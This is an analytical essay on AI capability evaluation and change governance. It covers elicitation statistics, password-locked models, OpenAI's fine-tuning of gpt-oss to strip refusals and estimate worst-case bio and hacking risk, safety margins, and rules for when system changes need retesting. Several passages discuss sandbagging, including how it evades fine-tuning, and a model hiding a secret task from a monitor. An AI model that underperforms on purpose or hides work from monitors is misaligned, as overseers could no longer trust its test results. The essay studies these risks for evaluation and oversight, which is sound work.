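Even a good search leaves statistical uncertainty. If a configuration fails all 30 attempts at a task, a true success rate of up to 9.5 percent is consistent with the result at 95 percent confidence, because 0.905^30 is about 0.05. At that rate, a user who made 20 independent attempts would have an 86 percent chance of at least one success. METR's example protocol (METR, 2024) recommends repeating the tests until the whole 95 percent confidence interval lies below the threshold, with a correction for choosing when to stop. If the interval never falls below the threshold, the developer should treat the model as having reached it.

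### Fine-tuning as a stronger probe

Prompting can miss an ability that the weights already contain. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) studied models trained to hide certain skills unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a small number of good demonstrations was often enough to recover the hidden skills, even when the demonstrations covered a narrow range of tasks. Without demonstrations, reinforcement learning on graded answers often worked too, though less reliably. Natural failures may behave differently from a deliberate lock. METR suggests using a password-locked model to check the evaluators, since a good evaluation should give the same final score with and without the lock.

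In August 2025, OpenAI used fine-tuning to estimate the worst-case risks of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without lowering its score on general science questions. It then trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on 264 hacking challenges with a terminal and a browser. The biology tasks included finding errors that o3 had inserted into published laboratory protocols.

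The biology training had a large effect on some tests. The released model scored zero on long questions about creating biological threats because it always refused, while the fine-tuned version scored above the approximate expert level of 20 percent. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one and scored lower on the other three. It did about as well as o3 on tests run with SecureBio. OpenAI had rated o3 below High, so the comparison supported releasing gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and to the browser.

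Hacking scores barely changed. The model had never refused these tasks, and browsing was rarely useful. Training raised its score on professional-level challenges only slightly, within ordinary variation. In five simulated networks, no tested model succeeded without hints. Wallace and colleagues also trained the model on another model's successful runs and had it choose among several actions at each step. None of these methods added more than four points.

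Repeated attempts were more promising for a patient attacker. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75 percent of them. Someone searching open-source code for flaws could tolerate that many failures, but an intruder on a live network would probably attract attention long before then.

These results support using fine-tuning to reveal capabilities that prompting misses, but fine-tuning can't supply a tool or scaffold that the test leaves out. Wallace and colleagues used simple scaffolds and acknowledged that subagents, specialized security software or combinations with other models might have raised the scores. A developer that wants its test to cover a future agent product therefore has to run the fine-tuned model in a strong scaffold.

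The small hacking gains are also weaker evidence of a ceiling than they seem. The model often wasted time on slow commands, mishandled tool output or gave up on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues treated these as failures of general agentic ability. But under METR's guidelines, giving up with plenty of budget left would be a spurious failure, which should be fixed before the final score is relied on.

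### Models that underperform on purpose

A model could also score poorly on purpose during a test, which is called sandbagging. Even with the right configuration and a generous budget, the tester might then record a score far below what the model would achieve after release. No fixed ε would cover this gap, because its size would depend on how much capability the model withheld.

Redwood Research argues that fine-tuning removes sandbagging only if the model also sandbags on the training tasks, the training penalizes it for doing so, and the penalty changes its behavior. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and randomly picks five for training and five for testing. If a model underperforms only on the task about colluding with other models, there is a 50% chance that this task will be in the test set. Training would then never penalize the sandbagging, and the low test score would look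 like a real limit on the model's ability.

Human demonstrations may also teach the wrong method. In one set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so training them to imitate people could make them worse. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem only if the graders can recognize when a model has done less than it could.

Developers can look for signs of sandbagging, such as a sudden break in the trend from smaller models or failures on easy tasks alongside success on hard ones. Redwood Research thought the models of its time probably couldn't sandbag selectively. Relying on that judgment is risky now, because GPT-6 Astra sometimes hid a secret task from a monitor when OpenAI told it to, although that doesn't show that it would underperform unprompted.

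### Whether the test tracks the harm

Even a perfect search for the strongest configuration finds only the model's highest possible score on the test. Evaluators use substitute tasks because they can't ask a model to help build a weapon and see whether the weapon works. Most of the biology tests used by Wallace and colleagues, for example, were harmless questions about steps that often hold back real attempts. A model could do well on them and still fail at the whole project, or do poorly and still help an attacker who takes a route the questions omit.

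METR's example protocol includes one explicit rule for getting from a score to a risk. It sorts tasks into levels by the time people need, with each level about four times as long as the last. The evaluator adds up the average success rates for the levels to get a total L, and converts it to a time horizon in hours:

H = 4^L / 60

A model that succeeds 100, 94, 80, 50 and 10 percent of the time at the five lowest levels, in ascending order, has a total of 3.34 and a horizon of 1.7 hours. In 2024, METR judged that a model with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe from autonomous action. METR called this bound very conservative and had no broader mapping from horizon to risk that it felt able to defend. Leading models now have horizons well above one hour, so evaluators can no longer use this rule to clear them.

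Faulty scoring can undermine the test as well. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, built their own program to grade software repairs after each round of an agent's work. When they ran it on 50 repairs known to be correct, it rejected 23. They found the faults before grading any agents, but an evaluator who skips this check could record too low a maximum score and mistake it for evidence of safety.

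### Scaffolds that improve after the test

Redwood Research warns that scaffolding and training methods may improve greatly after release, and that a developer probably can't build a test team as capable as the machine learning research community. It proposes treating a changing deployment as a series of fixed ones, with the developer testing the model under today's conditions and retesting it as better methods appear. The test team can use the same published methods as an attacker, so it can stay ahead of individual misusers without outperforming the whole field. This works only while the weights remain on secure servers, because a developer can't add restrictions to a stolen or downloaded copy.

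Periodic testing also depends on the system changing little between tests, but some agents rewrite their own tools and instructions as they work. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues distinguish this from two other ways to get more out of a model in use. Extra inference compute lets the system search among results that the model and its scaffold could already reach. Training during use changes the weights and can raise the model's ultimate limit. Rewriting the scaffold leaves the weights unchanged but may let the agent reach results it couldn't reach before. For example, an agent might write a script that isolates an unreliable software test, then keep using the script to check repairs it previously couldn't verify.

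Their theorem concerns an agent that revises its work in rounds. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, the first draft has quality V₀, and round *t* raises the expected quality by at least η*ₜ*. The gains can't add up to more than the room that was left:

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V₀

An agent that starts at 0.4 could gain 0.05 per round for at most 12 rounds. Over an unlimited number of rounds, the gains have to shrink toward zero.

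Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also assume that rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the set of changes an agent can reach, and that fixed weights limit the quality of everything reachable with any scaffold the model can construct to a maximum, V\*(W). If both assumptions hold, a system with fixed weights must eventually level off at or below V\*(W), but its progress before then may come in jumps. An auditor who checks only the weights would miss the changes that cause those jumps.

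The ceiling V\*(W) gives regulators limited reassurance, because nobody has measured it and it could lie far above a danger threshold. On any test with a maximum score, gains must eventually shrink even if the scaffold is growing, so shrinking gains don't prove that an agent's capabilities have a fixed limit. The distinction between fixed and growing scaffolds is still useful in practice, because a tester can raise a fixed scaffold's budget until its score levels off, but an agent that keeps new tools may be a different system a month later.

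Another of their results is that choosing the best answer from several agents can't beat what the best of those agents could eventually reach on its own. At practical budgets, though, ten runs often do better than one, so evaluators still need to test parallel attempts. A majority vote can beat the best single agent, but only if the agents fail on different tasks. Thirty agents built on one company's models mostly failed on the same tasks, and a majority of them failed each of 23 tasks out of 55.

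The experiments are consistent with the theory but do not test its central claim. Two Claude models each had four rounds to repair 55 software bugs, in five runs under each of three kinds of feedback. The average gain from each extra round fell from 0.097 to 0.036 to 0.033 for Haiku 4.5, and from 0.156 to 0.068 to 0.029 for Sonnet. The method may explain part of the decline, because agents stopped once they solved a task, which left the harder tasks for later rounds. In 401 real programming sessions with AI, the amount of code changed also tended to fall as a session went on. But 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools showed the same pattern, so people's ordinary editing habits could explain it.

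Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose a better experiment, which they did not run. It would hold one model fixed and add abilities one at a time, starting with running tests, then searching code, and finally writing and keeping tools. At each step, researchers would measure the share of tasks the model solves in at least one of many attempts. If that share never rose, the added abilities would not be expanding the set of tasks the model can solve. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 36 points on CORE-Bench in a different scaffold, which suggests that the share might rise, but that comparison can't show whether the model solved new tasks or more reliably solved ones it could already solve sometimes.

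A developer relying on the bounding argument could erase the agent's new tools and notes after every task so that they don't enlarge the tested set. If the product lets the agent keep them, the test should too, and it should run long enough for useful tools to accumulate.

### Adding a safety margin

No search is complete, so a developer needs to allow for what its tests missed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues quote it, calls one-time elicitation "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". In the notation above, M is at most the true maximum, and approval depends on choosing a large enough ε.

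Measure 4.1 of the Code of Practice requires companies to apply a safety margin before deciding that a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for possible capability improvements after the assessment, incomplete elicitation and safeguards that attackers might defeat. Companies must describe it in their reports to the AI Office. The Code doesn't set a number, but it mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments, which suggests a way to choose one. For each earlier model, a developer could compare the score it measured at release with the highest score anyone later obtained from the same weights, then use the larger gaps to set the next margin.

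In its March 2024 scaffold experiment, METR (2024) found that OpenAI's post-training had improved GPT-4 by about as much as moving METR's best agent from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's own work on the agent added only 8 points. The margin for a raw model should therefore be much larger than for one already trained to act as an agent. But 8 points would be a poor general allowance, since METR had only limited access to fine-tuning, the tasks did not focus on dangerous abilities, and the CORE-Bench gap was more than four times as large.

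Eli and Joel, two researchers working with SaferAI, which develops quantitative risk assessments, tried to forecast how upgrades would accumulate after a model's release. They extended the compute-equivalent gains collected by Davidson and colleagues into a trend over time, but called the resulting estimates very rough and concluded that the existing data were insufficient. They wanted experiments on how well upgrades combine, and direct tests of dangerous capabilities instead of converting gains into compute.

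Anthropic once used a fixed margin. Its first policy, adopted in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023), aimed to trigger stronger safeguards while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the level of concern. Effective compute is the amount of training computation, adjusted for improvements in training methods. The policy also scored autonomy tests cautiously, counting a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. A model with a 7 percent success rate on a task was therefore slightly more likely than not to pass it. Anthropic still acknowledged in the policy that nobody could truly put an upper bound on a generative model's capabilities.

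In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the sixfold buffer with two general requirements, to match the likely efforts of attackers and to estimate informally how further research would affect performance. It explained that specific methods could become outdated and that the science was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer needed. This is a fair account of the evidence, but the change makes the margin harder for outsiders to check, because an error in an informal estimate is much harder to point out than an error in a stated factor of six.

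### A worked margin

Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, upgrades could quickly use up the buffer. The policy required a new test after every fourfold increase in effective compute. Suppose a model was a factor of six below the level of concern, just far enough to avoid triggering the stronger safeguards. If the developer then increased its effective compute fourfold through training before the next test, a factor of 6/4 = 1.5 would remain. Upgrades that don't change the weights could add a combined compute-equivalent gain of at most 1.5 before the model reached the level of concern.

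If the weights stay fixed, the whole sixfold buffer is available. Suppose the developer adds a tool, a better scaffold and a larger token budget, each with a gain of 2 over the tested configuration. If the gains multiply, the total is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, which exceeds the buffer.

The total could be smaller if the upgrades overlap. The training methods that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave about 67 percent of the expected combined gain on a logarithmic scale. The same overlap here would reduce the total to 8^0.67, or about 4, which is within the buffer. Nobody knows whether scaffolds and tools overlap this much, so the same three upgrades could be safe or unsafe under the rule.

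The buffer would have to be 32-fold (4 × 8) to cover a full fourfold training interval and three upgrades that multiply. The safeguards would then apply five doublings of compute before the level of concern, compared with about 2.6 for the sixfold buffer, and many harmless models would trigger them.

Anthropic limited the problem by using the best elicitation methods it knew and by testing every three months, even without more training, for improvements in tools and fine-tuning. Only gains beyond the tested configuration count against the buffer. For instance, the LATS scaffold's estimated gain of more than tenfold would exceed the sixfold buffer by itself, but a developer that had already tested its model with LATS would not need to allow for it.

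## Defining permitted changes for the whole system

A developer that has tested a strong configuration and added a safety margin still needs to know which later changes require another test. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 set criteria for the whole system, not only its weights. Some list the components whose modification counts as a change, some cap the tools and computation a system may have, and some measure how much its behavior has changed.

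### Listing the components

Under the proposal in *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a developer would have to log and disclose, within a fixed period, any change to system prompts, safety classifiers, retrieval, routing, tool access, inference budgets or tokenizers (the software that cuts text into tokens). The developer would have to repeat its full safety evaluation only if benchmark scores or refusals shifted past a set threshold, or if the system gained a dangerous capability.

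Critics object that component lists would trigger constant reviews, and some proposals would do that. *Recursive Governance* (2026), written for banks, treats any edit to an agent's system prompt as a change to the model and suspends the agent until someone has reviewed it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) discusses tying an agent's permissions to a digital fingerprint of its prompt, model, tools and memory, so that changing any of these cancels the permissions. An agent that saved a note to memory after each of 1,000 daily tasks would need 1,000 new authorizations a day.

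Abraham and Bucknall largely avoid this problem by requiring a log entry for every change but tests for only a few. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) limits the work by having the developer record which safety evidence depends on which part of the system and, after a change, re-examine only the evidence that the change could affect. The developer can also use this record to tell when an approval has lapsed even though the agent hasn't changed, for instance when a market crash takes a trading agent outside the conditions it was tested in. Shajari tried the method only on simulated trading.

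A component list also depends on honest reporting, which outsiders can't currently check. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their models. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the system they were using was the one tested. DeepSeek served ten documented releases in nineteen months under the single name "deepseek-chat". Verification is technically feasible, since the hosting company Replicate already identifies each deployment by a fingerprint of its contents.

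### Capping tools and budgets

*The Inference Gap*, a poster by Piochi at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, identifies three gaps in rules based on training. Threshold decoupling, described earlier, means that a model trained below a compute threshold can perform like one trained above it. Evaluation staleness arises when a developer tests a model at one inference budget and later runs it with a larger one. Reasoning opacity means that auditors can't see the hidden reasoning of closed models, and that visible reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

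Piochi proposes one reform for each gap:

- The developer declares the largest reasoning budget per call that anyone can configure, and backs this up with signed technical specifications and logs.
- It runs its dangerous-capability tests at that budget.
- In high-risk uses, it logs the full reasoning for auditors and discloses training methods that make written reasoning less faithful.

Piochi argues that none of these reforms needs a research breakthrough and that the EU could add them to its Code of Practice as technical annexes. The argument is convincing for the first two reforms. But Piochi concedes that logs are valuable only if the written reasoning reflects the underlying computation, which remains an open research problem.

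The budget declaration comes closest to a cap, but a limit per call is too narrow. Piochi's example is a hacking agent that runs code, looks up newly published flaws and may call the model hundreds of times. With a limit of 100,000 tokens per call, 500 calls could still use 50 million. The cap should cover the whole task and every agent working on it.

A cap can also limit how independently an agent acts. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that an outside body run private tests and certify that an agent operates at a stated level of autonomy and no higher.

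Companies already have much of what they need to enforce caps. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of governing AI during use and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use, including token counts for each request, rate limits and controls on tool use. That finding assumes a cooperative company. Ansari rated none of the 20 adequate against a highly capable state running its own deployment.

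Caps don't detect a better scaffold that stays within them. Switching to Claude Code nearly doubled Claude Opus 4.5's CORE-Bench score at a lower cost, so a limit on computation would probably not have flagged the change.

### Measuring the change in behavior

*Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, proposes matching oversight to an update's effect. It presents a study by The Future Society, a civil-society group, and does not represent the OECD's official view. The group examined 143 updates that Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI announced between October 2023 and January 2025. It judged that 61.1 percent could increase systemic risk and that 4.8 percent focused on safety and security.

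Under the proposal, updates that expand capabilities, add features or bring a model to new platforms would require a comprehensive risk assessment. Minor performance improvements would get a simplified assessment or none, and regulators would encourage safety improvements. The proposal's examples of updates requiring a comprehensive assessment are longer outputs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, web search in Mistral's Le Chat and a Gemini app for iPhones.

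That top tier is too broad. A phone app may bring in many new users, but unlike web search, it cannot make the model more capable, so the two need different tests. The 61.1 percent amounts to about 87 updates in 16 months, or roughly one a month for each company. If each required a comprehensive assessment, a company would hardly finish one before starting the next.

A simple measure could help sort the updates. *RADE* (2026) uses the share of requests on which two consecutive versions choose different kinds of outcome, such as answering, refusing or taking an action:

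*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *x* is a request and *g*ₜ(*x*) is the outcome that version *t* selects. If an update makes the system answer 30 of 1,000 test requests that it used to refuse, and nothing else changes, *D* is 0.03. But if the system used to give a faulty laboratory protocol and now gives a correct one, *D* is zero because the system answered both times. *D* is therefore useful for checking refusals, but measuring capability requires separate tests.

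There is also no agreement on how large a change must be to matter. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends certificates that list the conditions they depend on and lapse after a material change, but notes that the field has no consensus on what should trigger recertification. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes a policy that requires new assessments only after improved capabilities are noticed, because by then the jump may be larger than the safeguards can handle. Behavioral measurements can show how serious a change is, but the developer needs a cap or a component list to know when to take them.

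Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, tested a gate that accepted or rejected changes to a simulated credit-screening agent based on measured errors. The weights stayed fixed, and the system could change only its instructions, its tool logic and its choice of routines from a fixed library. The gate accepted a change if it significantly reduced the targeted kind of error and introduced errors in no more than 0.5 percent of the cases the current version got right.

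The gate admitted 144 of 7,449 proposed changes, none of which increased errors on separate historical cases. Akhtyamov then replaced it with a check for fewer visible errors, which admitted 550 changes, 309 of them harmful. Analysts in the simulation reviewed every alarm but only 5 percent of cleared cases, so the system could appear to improve by raising fewer alarms. A developer that judges upgrades by user complaints could make the same mistake.

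The experiment used no language model, and the library already contained the correct repair. The separate cases came from the same stream as the gate's own cases, which made a clean result likely. The gate also blocked the correct repair in half the runs of the hardest setting.

### Judging a system by its differences

A developer can sometimes avoid a full assessment by arguing from an earlier one. If the old system's risk was R₀ and the differences add at most Δ, the new system is acceptable when R₀ + Δ is below the limit τ. In November 2025, METR used this kind of reasoning, without the formula, to assess OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

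METR had already concluded that incremental development beyond GPT-5 was unlikely to lead to AI that made AI researchers more than ten times as fast, or to AI that could obtain and defend the resources to run independently of people. It defined "incremental" as an improvement no greater than the one from o3 to GPT-5, with no meaningful risk-relevant change to affordances or architecture.

METR judged that the new model fit this description. Its 50 percent time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, and METR found no risk-critical changes to affordances, architecture or training incentives. The new model's horizon could plausibly have been from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. But both models attempted much the same tasks, so the errors in their estimates were highly correlated and the comparison was more reliable than either estimate alone.

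METR also looked for ways it might have underestimated the model. Removing faulty tasks and counting successful cheating as success raised the estimated time horizon to about 5 hours 15 minutes. Using OpenAI's Codex scaffold appeared to lower it to under an hour, although METR couldn't use exactly the same tasks. METR allowed 32 million tokens per task and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. Its worst-case projection for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, and it considered even a 20-hour horizon too short for either danger.

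This kind of reasoning requires a complete list of differences, and METR relied on OpenAI's word for part of it. OpenAI said it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically, and METR stated that it had not verified this. eWeek's *OpenAI Makes Coding Leap With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max Launch* describes two configuration changes at launch, a new extra-high reasoning setting and automatic compaction. METR tried compaction in a simple scaffold, but its report does not specify a reasoning setting.

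The list must also include the settings that customers control. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max system card* names configurable network access as one of the product's protections. A customer who opens that access gives the agent new ways to act, even if the model and product stay the same.

Evaluators should also define what counts as a small difference without relying on the result. METR acknowledged that its definition risked being circular, because nobody can tell whether a development is "incremental" in capability until they have measured the outcome. It now prefers to define development by inputs, such as elapsed time or added compute.

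The earlier assessment must also still apply and cover the harm in question. METR's projection covered six months and assumed no exceptional breakthrough or increase in compute. It did not assess misuse, so it would not help determine whether a chemistry tutor could safely have a browser.

### A worked plan

Suppose a company has approval for a research assistant that can search the web, use 5 million tokens per task and run one agent at a time. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends that a safety case record how the system can change during the period the case covers, so the approval includes a change plan. The company now proposes five changes.

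A weights-based rule might permit further training that uses less than 1 percent of the original compute, after a short test, and count nothing else as a change. A system-based rule would cap the tools, the total tokens per task and the number of agents, and specify which documents the assistant may search. Changes within those limits would need a short test, and changes beyond them would need a targeted assessment.

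| Proposed change | Weights-based rule | System-based rule | Test under the system-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with 0.5% of the original compute | Minor change | Permitted after a short test | Refusals and main capability scores, compared with the approved version |
| Code execution | Not a change | Targeted assessment | Hacking tasks and hidden instructions, scoring actions as well as replies |
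| 50 million tokens per task | Not a change | Targeted assessment | Dangerous-capability tests and conduct on long tasks, at the full budget |
| Twenty parallel agents | Not a change | Targeted assessment | The same tests with all twenty running and able to communicate |
| New document store | Not a change | Permitted after a short test if the documents fit the description; otherwise targeted assessment | Answers with and without the store, leaks and hidden instructions |

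Both rules treat the fine-tuning the same way. The test matters more than the amount of training, because OpenAI's work on gpt-oss showed that further training can remove refusals without reducing general ability. A measure like *RADE*'s would detect that change.

Once an assistant can run code, its old score on hacking tests is nearly useless. It may have failed those tests only because it couldn't run anything, so the company has to redo them from scratch.

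Suppose the assistant scored 20 percent on a dangerous-biology test, the warning level is 35 percent, and each doubling of the token budget adds 5 points. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, which would raise the score to about 37 percent, above the warning level. If performance had already leveled off at 5 million tokens, the score would stay near 20 percent. A forecast can justify running the test at the larger budget, but it can't replace the test because it depends on whether performance keeps improving.

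A cap of "5 million tokens per agent" would allow twenty agents to use 100 million tokens in total, twice the proposed larger budget. If one agent succeeds at a task 3 percent of the time, at least one of twenty independent agents would succeed 46 percent of the time. Agents that share their findings may do better still. A group may also behave worse than its members do alone.

The document store's risk depends on its contents. Most descriptions of permitted changes would cover a collection of product manuals but should exclude unpublished data on pathogens. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the term "asset gain" for capability that comes from restricted material the developer's testers never had. The company or agency that holds the material may then have to run the tests. For ordinary collections, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software*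 (2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of test cases and running them after any major update to the documents or the search ranking, to check for new errors, weaker refusals and leaks.

The five changes can combine in 32 ways, counting the original system. The company can measure capability with all five in place instead of testing every combination, and treat the weaker combinations as covered, subject to the limits of the bounding argument. If the full combination scores too high, the company can remove one change at a time, which takes five more tests. It still needs to test conduct separately at several settings.

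Testing all five together would be expensive. With 50 million tokens for each of twenty agents, one attempt could use a billion tokens. AISI's average run at 50 million tokens cost about $10, so each attempt might cost $200, and five attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $100,000. The same number of attempts with only the larger token budget would cost about $5,000. A company that doesn't need twenty agents can avoid most of the cost by not requesting them.

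Skilled labor would add to the cost, but most changes don't need the whole set of tests. *CASPER* (2026) describes a method for starting with tests of the behavior that a change is most likely to have damaged. *R-BED* (2026) separates continuous monitoring from scheduled reviews, scheduled attempts to defeat the safeguards, and reassessment after particular events.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends a more expensive arrangement for leading developers, in which outside evaluators work continuously inside the company. The US nuclear regulator similarly stations at least two inspectors at every plant. Embedded evaluators would catch changes quickly, but the arrangement takes up staff on both sides, creates security risks and could make the evaluators less independent. It would be excessive for a company with one modest assistant.

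### Changes split into small steps

A developer could avoid a threshold by dividing a large upgrade into small ones. If the plan allowed any budget increase of up to 30 percent without a test, ten such increases could multiply the budget almost fourteenfold. *RADE*'s measure, which compares consecutive versions, has the same weakness, and so does Akhtyamov's gate. Twenty changes that each caused errors in 0.5 percent of the previously correct cases could together cause errors in nearly 10 percent. No run with the gate accepted more than four changes, so the experiment did not test how errors accumulate over many changes.

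The remedy is to compare every new version, S′, with the last configuration that passed a full assessment, S₀. The distance measure of Pacchiardi and colleagues likewise uses a fixed starting point. A permitted-change class is then a set of pairs (S₀, S′) rather than a set of pairs of neighboring versions. S₀ changes only after another full assessment, so a developer gains nothing by splitting an upgrade into smaller steps.

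The comparison must also cover all the changes together. Code execution and a larger budget might each look harmless alone, but an agent with both could spend hours testing and correcting an attack. Developers may also tune their systems to a fixed set of test questions, deliberately or not. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the questions or letting qualified outsiders use private ones, though they expect this to reduce the problem rather than eliminate it.

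A scheduled review helps catch changes that nobody noticed but is a weak replacement for triggers, because customers may use an upgraded system for months before the next review. *Silent Revision* (2026) records that one developer replaced an effective-compute trigger with scheduled reports, and announced the new schedule without mentioning that it had removed the trigger.

### Scaffolds built by customers

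Customers can build a code tool or a twenty-agent program themselves, and the developer's change plan does not bind them. Goemans and colleagues argue that most systems built on leading models don't meaningfully advance what AI can do, so imposing frontier safety duties on every builder may be neither feasible nor useful. If a system is much more capable than its base model, they think its builder should take at least some of the responsibility. They acknowledge that those builders would be hard to find among so many.

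Developers could make this easier by publishing the limits of their tests. The research assistant's developer might state that it had tested the assistant with search, one agent and up to 5 million tokens per task. Customers would then need to run dangerous-capability tests only on changes that went beyond those limits. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* divides responsibility similarly in an example where a company, RobotCorp, builds a coding agent on Gemini 2.5. RobotCorp vouches for the agent with its scaffold and permissions, but not for the model.

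The developer of a closed model keeps part of the responsibility because every request passes through its servers or a hosting partner's. It can meter tokens, limit request rates and suspend accounts, but it may not be able to tell whether 100 million tokens came from twenty agents working on one task or from a thousand people asking small questions. The developer should therefore include strong public scaffolds in its own tests rather than rely on customers to report theirs.

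The developer also has to tell customers when it changes the model or its settings, because their test results apply only to the version they tested. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) advises customers to use a fixed model version where they can, record which model answered each request, and run a new audit when the provider announces a replacement. They should also save their prompts and scoring rules so they don't mistake a change in the test for a change in the model.

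*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that database code written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next, which the paper interprets as a sign of a silent change. A single failure could also be due to chance, so a customer should repeat the test several times before blaming the provider.

The developer of an open-weight model can't enforce limits after release, so its main responsibility is to test the strongest system a capable attacker might build before releasing the model. *The Inference Gap* recommends only that these developers disclose inference budgets in the model's documentation, which informs users but doesn't restrain them.

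After release, responsibility could pass to companies that host the model or sell agents built on it. Ansari notes that controls on a hosting platform can survive even when fine-tuning removes those inside the model. A host could therefore enforce caps on its own customers, and an agent's seller could test the finished product.

Nobody in this chain controls a person who runs the weights on private hardware. Cloud companies could look for unusual computing patterns on rented machines, but Goemans and colleagues doubt that dangerous work would reliably stand out, and they cite privacy law as another obstacle. They also suggest protections outside the AI system, such as screening by companies that make DNA to order.
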